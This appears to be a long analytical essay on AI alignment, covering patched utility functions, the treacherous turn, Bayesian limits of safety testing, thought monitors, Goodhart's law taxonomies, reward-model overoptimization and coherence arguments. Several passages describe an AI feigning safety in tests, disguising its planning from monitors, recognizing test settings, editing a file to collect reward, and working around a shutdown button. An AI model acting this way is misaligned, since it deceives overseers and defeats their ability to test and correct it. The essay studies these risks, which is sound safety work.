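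When programmers patch a utility function, they adjust U until the best policy in Π₁ is one they like. This satisfies the first inequality but does not constrain the best policy in Π₂. After the programmers ban tickling, the AI performs its tasks well again and passes its tests. Heroin was not an option in any of those tests, so the results would have been the same whether or not the patch covered heroin.

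The AI's need for a patch is itself a warning. Arbital argues that a system with known loopholes probably has others, and that a much smarter version is likely to find them. So if two AIs have passed the same tests, the one that needed no patches gives more reason for confidence.

Patching can even weaken the guarantee about barrel A. If programmers keep adding patches until the AI passes a fixed set of 1,000 tests, they have fitted the patches to those tests, so the final score is little evidence of how the AI would do on other tests of the same kind. They can fix this by using 1,000 new tests, but they will still learn nothing about heroin if the new tests offer the same narrow range of options.

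### Danaher's objection

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher examines the obvious objection to Bostrom, that engineers could keep an AI in a realistic simulation, test it many times, and release it only if it always behaved well. Danaher called this the safety test objection in a version quoted on Arbital. Bostrom answers that an unfriendly AI would behave well in the simulation so that people would let it out.

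Danaher compares this answer with an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers treat suffering that seems pointless, such as that of a deer burning to death unseen in a forest fire, as evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so people cannot infer that the suffering really is pointless. Critics respond that this would leave a believer unsure whether to rescue a dying child, since the child's suffering might also serve some greater good.

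Danaher sees a similar problem in Bostrom's position. If an AI might be hiding its abilities, then Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing system Watson might already be dangerous and waiting for a chance to act. He considers two opposite conclusions. If the suspicion is absurd, Bostrom should revise the idea of a treacherous turn, and engineers can go on relying on careful tests. If it is justified, people should be even more worried than Bostrom is and stop AI research altogether. Danaher does not choose between them, but he wants participants in the debate to decide how plausible a scenario has to be before anyone acts on it.

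### The con man and the five-dollar bills

In a reply quoted on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts much of Danaher's concern. Suppose someone is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. On Tuesday, you repeatedly ask this person for five-dollar bills and get one each time. An altruist would hand them over, but so would a con man who was after the ten billion. Receiving the bills is therefore almost no evidence of which one you are dealing with.

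In Bayesian terms, the strength of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Here the ratio is close to 1. A later dialogue, *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, makes the same point with a Ponzi scheme, whose operator pays his early investors to attract new ones.

Arbital rejects the comparison with sceptical theism because the two hypotheses make very different predictions. Anyone who imagines being a con man can predict that he would offer a warm handshake, but nobody who had never heard of smallpox would predict that a benevolent superintelligence would create it. This is a good answer to the charge that Bostrom's argument would justify doubting anything, but it doesn't show how likely a deceptive AI is in the first place.

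### One update

Suppose that, before testing an AI, engineers think it has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, a 30 per cent chance of being openly unsafe, and a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe but pretending to be safe. A safe AI or a pretender passes the full set of tests 99 per cent of the time, while an openly unsafe AI passes 1 per cent of the time.

When the AI passes, the engineers multiply each starting probability by the matching chance of a pass:

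- Safe: 0.50 × 0.99 = 0.495
- Openly unsafe: 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.003
- Pretending: 0.20 × 0.99 = 0.198

These add up to 0.696, and dividing each by the total gives the updated probabilities. Suppose the engineers also have a record of the AI's thoughts. A monitor scans it for any intention to deceive and would raise an alarm for 90 per cent of pretenders and 5 per cent of other AIs. The last column shows the probabilities if the monitor raises no alarm.

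| Hypothesis | Before testing | After passing the tests | After no alarm from the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 71.1% | 95.4% |
| Openly unsafe | 30% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Pretending | 20% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The tests are useful because they nearly rule out an openly unsafe AI. But they leave the odds between a safe AI and a pretender at 5 to 2, so the probability that the AI is pretending rises from 20 to 28.4 per cent. Further tests of the same kind could never raise the probability of safety above 5/7, or about 71.4 per cent.

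That ceiling depends on the starting probabilities. If the engineers had given pretending a probability of 0.1 per cent and open misbehaviour 49.9 per cent, tests could have raised the probability of safety to 99.8 per cent. Nobody needs to worry about Watson, because a system that shows no sign of being able to plan a deception starts with a very low probability of carrying one out. Danaher's question about standards of plausibility is therefore largely about what starting probability a given system should be given.

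Yudkowsky's ratio of 1 also assumes that the con man never gives himself away. If each test had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing a pretender, only about 0.7 per cent of pretenders (0.99⁵⁰⁰) would survive 500 tests. In practice the tests would not be independent, since the pretenders that survive the first hundred are probably the careful ones. Even so, an AI that has only just learned to deceive may be bad at it, and ordinary tests could catch it. A pretender that can recognise a test is harder to catch, and some trained language models behave well only in settings that resemble tests.

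### Evidence the reply leaves open

Yudkowsky's reply applies to the short-term consequences of an AI's outward behaviour. He suggests monitoring the AI's thoughts and keeping a record that nobody can erase, so that the AI's first intention to hide something is recorded before the AI can hide it. Arbital compares this to doing business only with entrepreneurs who have worn a thought recorder since birth, whose records would include the moment they first thought of fooling the recorder.

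Bostrom is less hopeful in passages that Danaher quotes. He uses "conception of deception" for the moment when an AI first realises that it should deceive people. After that, the AI might quickly disguise its planning as a harmless internal process. An AI that already suspected surveillance could adjust its thoughts from the start. The monitor's 90 per cent success rate in the example is therefore plausible only if recording begins before the AI knows enough to evade it and the engineers can interpret the recordings.

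Engineers could also look for an internal property that would imply good behaviour later, such as a goal that gives the AI no reason to resist correction. Arbital does not rule out this kind of evidence, but warns that some of its arguments also apply to internal signs, especially signs the AI could try to obscure.

Outward tests are more useful against "more options", because an AI that has no reason to hide its preferences will act on them when it gets the chance. The programmers could put the smile-producing AI in a simulation where it has a supply of heroin and watch what it does. Such a test works only for options that the programmers can think of and simulate.

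If the programmers respond to an alarm by penalizing every thought that the monitor flags, they have added another patch. The objection that Soares and colleagues raised to penalties for deception then applies to this patch too.

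## From Goodhart's Curse to taxonomies of Goodhart's law

Arbital lists Goodhart's Curse among the causes of "more options, more problems", in which an AI turns to a bad option that it had not found during testing. Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for a combination of two older ideas, one from economics and one from decision analysis.

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers try to use it for control. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of a rule that banks must hold capital reserves of 3 per cent. Accountants respond to the rule by rearranging the balance sheets so that as much as possible counts as reserves, which makes the figure a worse guide to whether a bank is stable.

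### The optimizer's curse

The optimizer's curse can occur without anyone responding to the measure. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered analysts who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option will tend to disappoint them, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too high. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so the average disappointment will also be 0.85. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures, but still found that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

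Arbital's example shows that the curse can lead an agent to choose a bad action, not just to overestimate the action it chooses. The agent has ten possible actions. Five are worth 10 each, and its estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and its estimates have a standard deviation of 100.

The highest of the five estimates for good actions averages about 12.3. The chance that the estimate for any one bad action exceeds this is

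P(Z > (12.3 + 20)/100) ≈ 0.373

where Z is a standard normal variable. The chance that at least one of the five does so is about

1 − 0.627⁵ ≈ 0.90

The agent therefore picks a bad action about nine times in ten and averages roughly −17, compared with −5 if it picked at random. The error rate also depends on the number of options. With only one action of each kind, the agent would pick the bad one about 38 per cent of the time.

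Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, which they described as "disciplined skepticism". The agent pulls each estimate towards the value it expected beforehand, and pulls harder when the estimate is less reliable:

adjusted value = m + s²/(s² + e²) × (estimate − m)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the values the agent expected, and e is the standard deviation of the error. If m is 0 and s is 20, an estimate of 96 for a bad action shrinks to 3.7, while an estimate of 12.3 for a good one shrinks only to 12.2. The agent now picks a bad action less than 1 per cent of the time.

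The correction works only if the agent knows how unreliable its estimates are. If it thinks the error on the bad actions is 10 when it is really 100, it goes back to picking one of them about 89 per cent of the time. According to Arbital, a search over a very wide space will probably find such flaws in the prior or in the estimates of variance.

### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to an AI's whole utility function. For any option x,

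U(x) = V(x) + [U(x) − V(x)]

An option can score well on U because it is good, because U overstates its value, or both. An agent that looks for the highest U will therefore tend to find options that U overrates, even if U is right on average across all options. The agent can do this without knowing what people value or wanting to thwart them. A more powerful agent searches a larger space and can find smaller flaws in the definition of U. It doesn't have to consider every option separately, since a search that raises one plan's score in small steps will also favour changes whose value U overstates.

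An obvious remedy is to have the AI treat U as an estimate. Arbital's analysis of this idea distinguishes three quantities: V is what people truly value, T is the formal target that the programmers tell the AI to learn, and U is the AI's current estimate of T. As the AI learns more, its errors in estimating T gradually disappear, but learning more about T does nothing to correct a difference between T and V.

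Suppose the programmers define T in terms of human brains. A young AI knows little about brains, so it treats what people say as evidence about T and listens when they warn it not to kill the housecat. Later, it scans a brain in enough detail to work out T exactly. The programmers' definition favours giving people heroin, because that is what brains "want" most. When people shout at the AI to stop, it learns nothing new about T, so uncertainty no longer keeps it from the mistake.

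Uncertainty could still help with some patches. An AI that treated the ban on heroin as evidence about T, rather than as a fixed penalty on its score, might avoid cocaine as well. This depends on the AI drawing the right lesson from the ban, and on T being close enough to V for that lesson to hold.

Programmers might instead try to keep the AI permanently uncertain. Arbital points out that if no evidence can resolve the uncertainty, shouts of "stop" can't resolve it either. An AI that avoids everything that might be bad may never act at all. If the programmers then switch off its caution in cases that seem safe, the AI's search will exploit any flaw in how they defined those cases.

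*AISC team report* (2023), from a project at AI Safety Camp, accepts that an agent with ideal beliefs about values would do best by maximizing expected utility, because it would already have allowed for any overestimate that its evidence could reveal. But the report adds that suitable prior beliefs are hard to specify, that the calculations may be too large to carry out, and that the best actions are usually far from those whose true value the designers know. The agent must therefore rely most on its prior beliefs where there is the least evidence to check them.

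### Garrabrant's four types

In December 2017, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, distinguished four ways a proxy can fail. The table gives the basketball examples from his *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

| Type | How the proxy fails | Simple model | Basketball example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for its error | U = V + X, where X is noise | Height helps, but a random person 2.13 metres tall is probably not as good as the best player, who is 1.91 metres |
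| Extremal | Very high proxy values occur in unusual conditions, where the old relationship fails | V rises with U up to some point and then falls | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal | V causes U, and someone changes U directly | A person who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
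| Adversarial | Another agent, with a goal W, makes high U coincide with high W | The agent knows that others select on U | A player who wants to join a professional team lies about his height |

If V and the noise X in the regressional model are independent, normally distributed and have a mean of zero, then

E[V | U = u] = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²) × u

where σ_V and σ_X are their standard deviations. If these are equal, an option that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected true value of 2. This is a disappointment, but an option that scores 3 has an expected value of only 1.5. Garrabrant therefore calls regressional failure the most benign type and advises choosing the highest proxy value anyway. That advice assumes that all the estimates are about equally reliable. He also classes the optimizer's curse as regressional, but in Arbital's example of ten actions, following his advice is worse than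 choosing at random.

For extremal failure, Garrabrant imagines that U and V are positively correlated but can only take values inside a circle of radius R. Someone samples points and picks the one with the highest U. At first, taking more samples improves the chosen point on both measures. With enough samples, though, the chosen point lies near U = R and V = 0, on the edge of the circle, where the correlation found among typical points is irrelevant.

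Causal failure does not occur when people only choose among existing cases instead of intervening. A scout who picks tall people will still find some good players, but nobody grows taller by practising basketball. Garrabrant couldn't think of a good AI example. *Countdown-Code* now provides one with its test environment, where a language model that edits a file to collect its reward changes the measure without solving the problem.

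His main AI example of adversarial failure is the treacherous turn. In this example, V is doing what people want forever, U is doing what people want during training, and W is whatever the AI wants to do later. An AI with goal W has a reason to score well on U.

### Finer divisions

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic model, a "regulator" cannot observe the goal G, so it permits only states in which the metric M is at least some threshold c. They divide every type except regressional into subtypes.

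Extremal failures have two causes. One is an inadequate model, such as a straight line fitted to data that are almost straight in the observed range. Optimization may then move to values where the curvature matters. The other is a change of regime, in which the relationship itself is different outside that range. The paper's example is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer predict damage in the same way.

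They divide causal failures according to where the regulator intervenes:

- **A shared cause.** A teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills. This may raise their scores on two tests, but it weakens the correlation between them.
- **An intermediate step.** The regulator fixes a variable that links the goal to the metric, so the metric no longer responds to the goal.
- **The metric itself.** A teacher changes the grades without teaching anyone anything.

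Their adversarial types depend on whether the regulator offers an incentive. In the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British offer a reward for dead cobras and people breed cobras to collect it. No reward is necessary if an agent can exploit a selection that the regulator is going to make anyway. Their model of this case is

M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A × X

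where R stands for the regulator and A for the agent. If X averages zero and is independent of the agent's goal G_A, then M_A has no overall correlation with G_A. But when the regulator selects states with high M_R, most of them have a positive X, and among those states a high M_A does go with a high G_A. The regulator's own selection makes the agent's metric useful to the agent.

### How the Arbital concepts fit

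| Arbital concept | Closest type | What the type does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's Curse | Regressional and extremal | The growth of the error as the AI becomes more capable |
| Edge instantiation | Extremal | The prediction that the solution lies at a limit of what is possible |
| Context disaster through more options | Extremal, through a change of regime | The fact that the AI's own learning brings the new regime within reach |
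| Treacherous turn | Adversarial | Very little |
| Nearest unblocked strategy | Usually extremal in each round | The resemblance between one bad option and the next |
| Patch resistance | None | Whether a fix removes the cause of the problem |

Some of these matches are disputable. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025) treats edge instantiation as basically the same as Goodhart's law, especially its extremal and causal forms.

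Both taxonomies fit the nearest unblocked strategy and patch resistance worst, because they describe how a proxy fails but not what happens after a repair. Suppose, in Arbital's example with ten actions, that the agent picks a bad action and the programmers ban it. The agent's next choice is also bad about 68 per cent of the time. If they ban that one too, the chance that the following choice is bad falls to about 44 per cent. Bans gradually work here because there are only five bad actions and the programmers keep banning them. A rich domain might have far more bad actions than the programmers could ban.

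The errors in this example are independent, so the agent's second bad choice doesn't resemble its first. The word "nearest" in Yudkowsky's phrase applies only when similar options share errors, as heroin and cocaine do on the happiness measure. A taxonomy of repairs would therefore have to record how errors are related across options. It could then distinguish a patch that removes one error from a patch that removes the common source of many.

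In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), David Manheim regards regressional and extremal failures as over-optimization mistakes that people should be able to avoid, since they already know what to be concerned about. But designers can know that a measure will fail at some extreme without knowing where, or whether a given patch has made the AI's behavior safer.

### When the curse applies

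Arbital concedes that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse, and it includes a counterexample from Garrabrant. Suppose the true value V and the proxy U are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option with a proxy score of 6 then has an expected true value of 3. This is only half its score but still three standard deviations above the mean, and choosing the highest U is the best way to get a high V.

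The smiling faces example is different because the relationship between smiles (U) and happiness (V) is lopsided. If an AI made people truly happy, there would be more smiles than usual, though perhaps only one for every 10³⁰ that were physically possible. But an AI that maximized smiles would produce no happiness.

A comment on Arbital connects this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a neural network misclassifies them. Images have so many pixels that a search can usually find a combination that looks nothing like a dog but that the network labels "dog" with great confidence. The Gaussian case has no such input to manipulate. The commenter suggests that an AI optimizing a friend's values instead of one's own might do less harm, because friends recognise similar features of the world and differ mainly in how much weight they give them.

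Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas published results on this problem in 2023. They modelled the score U as V + X, where the error X is independent of V, and asked what happens to the expected value of V among options whose U exceeds a rising threshold. The answer depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. If the error has a light tail, the expected value of V can keep rising as selection gets stronger. If the error has a heavy tail and V has a light one, the expected value of V eventually returns to its overall average, because an extremely high score is then far more likely to result from a very large error than from a high V.

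The invented numbers below show the effect. True values and ordinary errors are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the last column, one option in every 1,000 instead has an error of 20, to represent a heavy tail.

| Options selected by proxy score | Average true value, ordinary errors only | Average true value, with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.23 |
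| Top 1% | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 0 |

Designers who tested only mild selection would see almost no difference between the two proxies. Under the strongest selection, every option chosen with the flawed proxy is one of the rare errors, and the average value falls to 0. Optimization is then useless but not disastrous. It would be disastrous only if large errors also tended to be harmful. If the overrated options were worth −10 on average, for example, the last figure would be −10.

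*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, and that a long tail can make optimization counterproductive. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises this and later work by distinguishing three regimes. In benign Goodhart, optimization remains useful. In weak Goodhart, the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero among the best-scoring options. In strong Goodhart, that correlation becomes negative, and further optimization makes the outcome worse.

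Maier and colleagues conclude that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers need to limit optimization. They reason that nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure the tail of the discrepancy, and that a proxy for complicated human preferences leaves many dimensions in which errors could grow. This is a good reason not to assume the benign regime, but a weaker reason to expect the strong one, because ignorance about a tail does not make it heavy and the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping optimization early enough to leave a safety margin, but they argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers wouldn't know how large the margin was.

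### Features the proxy leaves out

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell took a different approach in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), which doesn't involve random errors. The philosopher Sven Neth restates and criticizes their results in a forthcoming paper, *Against Proxy Optimization*. In the model, the world has n features that affect how good it is, and the proxy includes only some of them. Each feature has a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature uses more of them.

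Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles on a state with the highest possible proxy score, every omitted feature is at its lowest value in that state. If an omitted feature were any higher, the AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts. This is a precise version of Russell's remark about unconstrained variables. The proof assumes that every feature uses resources, just as play in the school timetable disappeared because it competed for hours. The colour of the walls didn't use any hours, so it could stay the same.

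In Neth's example, the features are happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither feature can fall below 0, and the limit on resources is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Suppose the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, with a true utility of 6. Some resources are unused, so happiness can rise to about 3.58 without any loss of beauty, raising true utility to 6.58. After that, each gain in happiness reduces beauty. When x reaches 4, y has fallen to 2 and true utility is back at 6. The proxy reaches its maximum at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where true utility has fallen to 4.25. The best possible state, with both features at about 3.32, has a true utility of 6.64.

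However, losing an omitted feature isn't always harmful. If the limit were x + y ≤ 5, true utility were x + 2y and the proxy were y, the AI would reduce x to zero and reach the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a compactness condition, which requires that, for every level of true utility, the states within the limit at or above that level form a closed and bounded set when the features' minimum values are ignored. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimizing any proxy can push true utility down to any level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

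Neth argues that compactness is too weak and too strong. It is too weak because an omitted feature may have a floor that prevents serious harm. In the example with happiness and beauty, a world that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 has a true utility of 4, so ending at 4.25 is an improvement. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function that has a worst possible value, and proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

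He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. It guarantees that fully optimizing the proxy will miss the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. It guarantees that fully optimizing the proxy will make the world worse than it was. Actual Balance holds in the world that starts with both features at 3, but not in the one that starts with both at 2.

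Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is supposed to prove, since it states directly that losing the omitted feature would be worse than doing nothing. It is useful because it turns a vague worry about proxies into a question people can discuss for a particular case, namely whether any amount of what the proxy counts would make up for having none of what it leaves out. Most parents, for example, would probably say that high exam marks could not make up for a child having no play at all.

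All these results concern the end of an optimization process and don't show how soon a proxy starts to do harm. Neth acknowledges this limitation, which matters for AI because developers can stop training long before a proxy reaches its maximum.

### Measuring the peak

Experiments on language models have measured the rise and fall that these theories predict. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, studied what happens when a language model optimizes this score too far.

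They could not keep asking people to judge answers, so they used a large "gold" reward model as a substitute for human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized answers against the proxies and measured the result with the gold model. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score typically rose, levelled off and then fell. When the language model simply generated n answers and kept the one with the best proxy score, the gold score was close to

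R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxy models, and proxies trained on more comparisons, generally made overoptimization less severe.

This experiment is clearer evidence for Goodhart's law than a story about heroin, because the researchers could measure both the proxy and the "true" goal. But the "true" goal was another neural network, so the curve shows how one reward model's scores diverge from another's. The proxy also stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how a system responds to a patch.

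*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Karwowski and colleagues, points out that optimizing a learned reward model changes the kinds of behaviour the model has to judge. They found a similar decline in simulated environments and developed a rule for stopping optimization before the decline begins, which requires a bound on how far the proxy can be from the true reward. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that using several reward models together reduces overoptimization. Neth notes, however, that even a set of proxies can all miss the same feature.

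Kwa, Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that if a reward has heavy-tailed errors, a model may score highly with no real gain, even when it is penalized for moving away from the original model. But when they measured existing reward models, the results were consistent with light tails, which counts against treating strong Goodhart as the default for those models. This doesn't settle the question for other sources of reward, such as tests of whether a program works, where a single flaw may let a model get full marks without writing a working program.

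### Changing the proxy

Neth extends the argument to decision theory, which recommends maximizing a utility function. A function that captures everything people value is too complicated to write down, so any function simple enough to use is a proxy and may eventually fail. He argues that this is a problem for any decision procedure that maximizes a fixed function, including cost-benefit analysis. A proxy can improve matters for a long time before it does harm, so the argument doesn't show that people should stop using proxies.

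Neth considers whether people could avoid the harm by changing the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work, assuming compactness. At each stage, the proxy must include the features to which true utility is most and least sensitive, relative to their cost, while everything else stays constant. The AI then trades only what matters least for what matters most, and it ends at the best possible state. Neth objects that people would have to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and that if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy.

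Unlike the taxonomies, this theorem covers repeated repairs, but those repairs are very different from the programmers' penalties. A ban on heroin still lets the AI sacrifice everything else that the measure of happiness omits.

Neth finds it more realistic to run an optimizer until things start to get worse, then switch it off and look for a better proxy. People don't need to measure true utility for this, but they need to know whether it is rising or falling, and the damage may take time to appear. They also need an AI that lets them switch it off. Neth's model treats such an AI as a utility maximizer. He calls this assumption controversial but sets that issue aside.

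## What the concepts assume about expected-utility maximizers

Yudkowsky's concepts depend to different degrees on the assumption that an AI is an expected-utility maximizer. That assumption combines properties that a system could have separately. An AI might search widely for plans but change its goal from week to week, or it might keep one goal but stop at the first decent plan.

### Six assumptions

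The happiness example relies on six assumptions about the AI, the programmers' patches and the way the AI develops:

1. The AI chooses actions for their consequences. Arbital lists this as a precondition, while also allowing for "some other search" that could come across a similar option meeting the same criterion.
2. The AI searches a wide policy space, in which the options near a banned one are "too complicated for us to be certain" that anybody has described them all.
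3. The AI comes close to full maximization. After a ban, according to Arbital's article on edge instantiation, "the maximum over the remaining solution space" is likely to lie at another extreme.
4. One criterion survives the patch. A substitute appeals to the AI because it meets "the same criterion that originally promoted" the blocked option. Arbital's article on context disasters describes patches that "only blocked one expression" of an underlying tendency.
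5. The patch covers only what its wording covers. The AI's next plan makes "the minimum adjustment necessary to evade the boundaries of the penalty term".
6. The AI's capability grows while its criterion stays fixed. The programmers give the AI more computing power, but apart from adding penalties, they leave its measure of happiness alone.

| Assumption | Concepts that need it | What remains if it is weakened |
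|---|---|---|
| Choice by consequences | Nearest unblocked strategy (or a similar search), treacherous turns, patch resistance through instrumental convergence | Any process that ranks options by a score can still pick overrated or extreme ones |
| Wide policy space | All five | Designers can check every option, as in tic-tac-toe |
| Near-complete maximization | Edge instantiation, and Goodhart's Curse at its worst | Bad substitutes become likely instead of certain, and extremes become rarer |
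| A criterion that survives the patch | Nearest unblocked strategy, context disaster, patch resistance through instrumental convergence | The new criterion may be another bad proxy |
| A patch that covers only its wording | Nearest unblocked strategy, patch resistance through instrumental convergence, context disaster through patching | The patch may cover the neighbours, but it may also cover too much |
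| Growing capability with a fixed criterion | Context disaster, and the later rounds of the nearest unblocked strategy | The AI can still use substitutes it already knows, which prompt testing can catch |

Edge instantiation and Goodhart's Curse require the fewest assumptions, because each can occur in a single choice that nobody has tried to patch. The assumptions behind patch resistance depend on its source. An AI that keeps getting around a shutdown button must keep its original goal throughout. The example of the programmers who moved from smiles to brain states doesn't require this, because they gave their AI a new goal each time.

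Even an AI that maximizes fairly carelessly can settle on the nearest unblocked strategy when the substitute scores far above every acceptable option. In the heroin example, suppose the programmers have penalized heroin, the AI has discovered cocaine, and it picks each of its eight options with a probability proportional to e^(score/T), where a larger T means a more careless choice. With T = 10, it picks cocaine 98.6 per cent of the time. With T = 50, it still picks cocaine 37 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as the next most likely option, treating chronic pain.

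### Would anyone build such a system?

Christiano's objection on Arbital, that sensible researchers would avoid explicit goals anyway, applies to more than penalties. He regards "do X but not Y" as one of many makeshift stand-ins for human values, none of which he finds promising. He argues that if people want a system to maximize something they can't define explicitly, they have to build one that doesn't maximize anything explicitly defined. He wasn't sure that he and Yudkowsky really disagreed. He suggested that when AI researchers deny that one of Yudkowsky's difficulties is real, they may only mean that advanced systems won't pursue explicitly represented goals.

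Yudkowsky tried to find a proposition that he and Christiano would dispute, and suggested that advanced agents will be consequentialists or "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would, and expected Christiano to offer approval-directed agents as an exception. Christiano had proposed this kind of agent, which takes whichever action it predicts its overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that these agents would also turn out to maximize something once somebody worked out the design in more detail.

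Choosing the action with the highest predicted rating is a kind of maximization. If the agent compares enough actions, it will overestimate the ratings of some. But an overseer who disapproves of heroin would presumably disapprove of cocaine too, so an agent that predicts ratings well has no reason to switch from heroin to cocaine.

Yudkowsky planned to trace the problem to "consequentialism and/or bounded maximizing" in the edit he promised Christiano. He concedes with "bounded" that a real agent won't find the best option, and his "and/or" leaves open whether it chooses by consequences at all.

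Christiano was largely right about the designs people would build. Developers train language models on examples and ratings and don't write out a utility function, although some rewards are explicit measures, such as tests of whether a program works. It is less clear whether such training produces systems that maximize something, as Yudkowsky expected.

### Money pumps

Yudkowsky expects this partly because of the coherence argument, which Arbital's *optimized agent appears coherent* presents in two steps. First, an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes leave itself worse off by its own standards. Second, strong enough optimization will remove such behaviour.

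The standard example comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. An agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. It starts in Berkeley and pays $50 each for taxis to San Francisco, to San Jose, and back to Berkeley, spending $150 to end up where it started. No utility function fits these preferences, because each city would need a higher number than the one before it, all the way round the circle. Decision theorists call this cycle of payments a money pump. They call the agent's behaviour a dominated strategy, because staying in Berkeley would have saved it $150 and been no worse in any other respect it cares about.

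Another example involves risk. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 9 per cent chance of $5 million to a 10 per cent chance of $1 million. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0, someone with both preferences would need

u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m)

0.09 × u($5m) > 0.1 × u($1m)

Dividing the second line by 0.1 gives the reverse of the first, so no utility function fits both. Someone with these preferences would pay a penny to swap the 10 per cent gamble for the 9 per cent one. Suppose they then win the first stage of the gamble, which is decided by a die roll, and can choose between a certain $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. They would pay another penny to swap back to the $1 million.

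Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) applies the same reasoning to Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with $100 million. If Robert spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one child but refuses $100,000 for a dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. If moving money would save no more lives, his choices will look as though he puts a consistent price on a life, apart from complications with options too large for his budget. Yudkowsky stresses that this proves nothing about Robert's psychology. Robert may never think of a figure, and his choices may fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000.

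The nearest unblocked strategy requires more than a utility function that describes the AI's behaviour. When programmers patch an AI, they change some of its behaviour, so a function that merely described the old behaviour no longer applies. The AI will look for another way to get the same result only if something inside it still favours that result.

The argument that waste pushes agents towards coherence doesn't assume that they have studied decision theory. Programmers who see their AI paying for circular taxi rides will probably fix it, and reinforcement learning would tend to favour an agent that kept the money. But Arbital acknowledges several gaps in the argument. Perfect consistency takes too much computation for any real agent, so the claim is only that people can't predict a specific, wasteful inconsistency in advance. Some inconsistencies may do the agent no harm. Developers might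 also get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware and preventing it from modifying itself. There may also be an undiscovered alternative better than decision theory.

Arbital therefore concludes that coherence "should not be a load bearing premise" of a safe way to develop AI unless there are other safeguards. A warning can still reasonably rest on the same premise, since a danger can be worth preparing for even if it is far from certain.

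### Any behaviour maximizes something

Late in 2018, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that coherence rules out no behaviour at all. Take any policy π and let h be a complete history of what an agent observes and does. Then define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is one that π would take, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows any policy π maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximizes a function that values twitching in exactly that way. The taxi passenger maximizes one that values taking those three rides in that order. The money pump leaves the passenger worse off only if they care about their location and money, and not about how they got there.

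This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict from coherence that an AI will work around patches. If someone straps down the twitching robot's left arm, the robot has no reason to look for another way to get the same result. An AI that wants happy brain states does, because many different actions can produce them. The prediction therefore requires a utility function that scores results, and coherence alone doesn't supply one.

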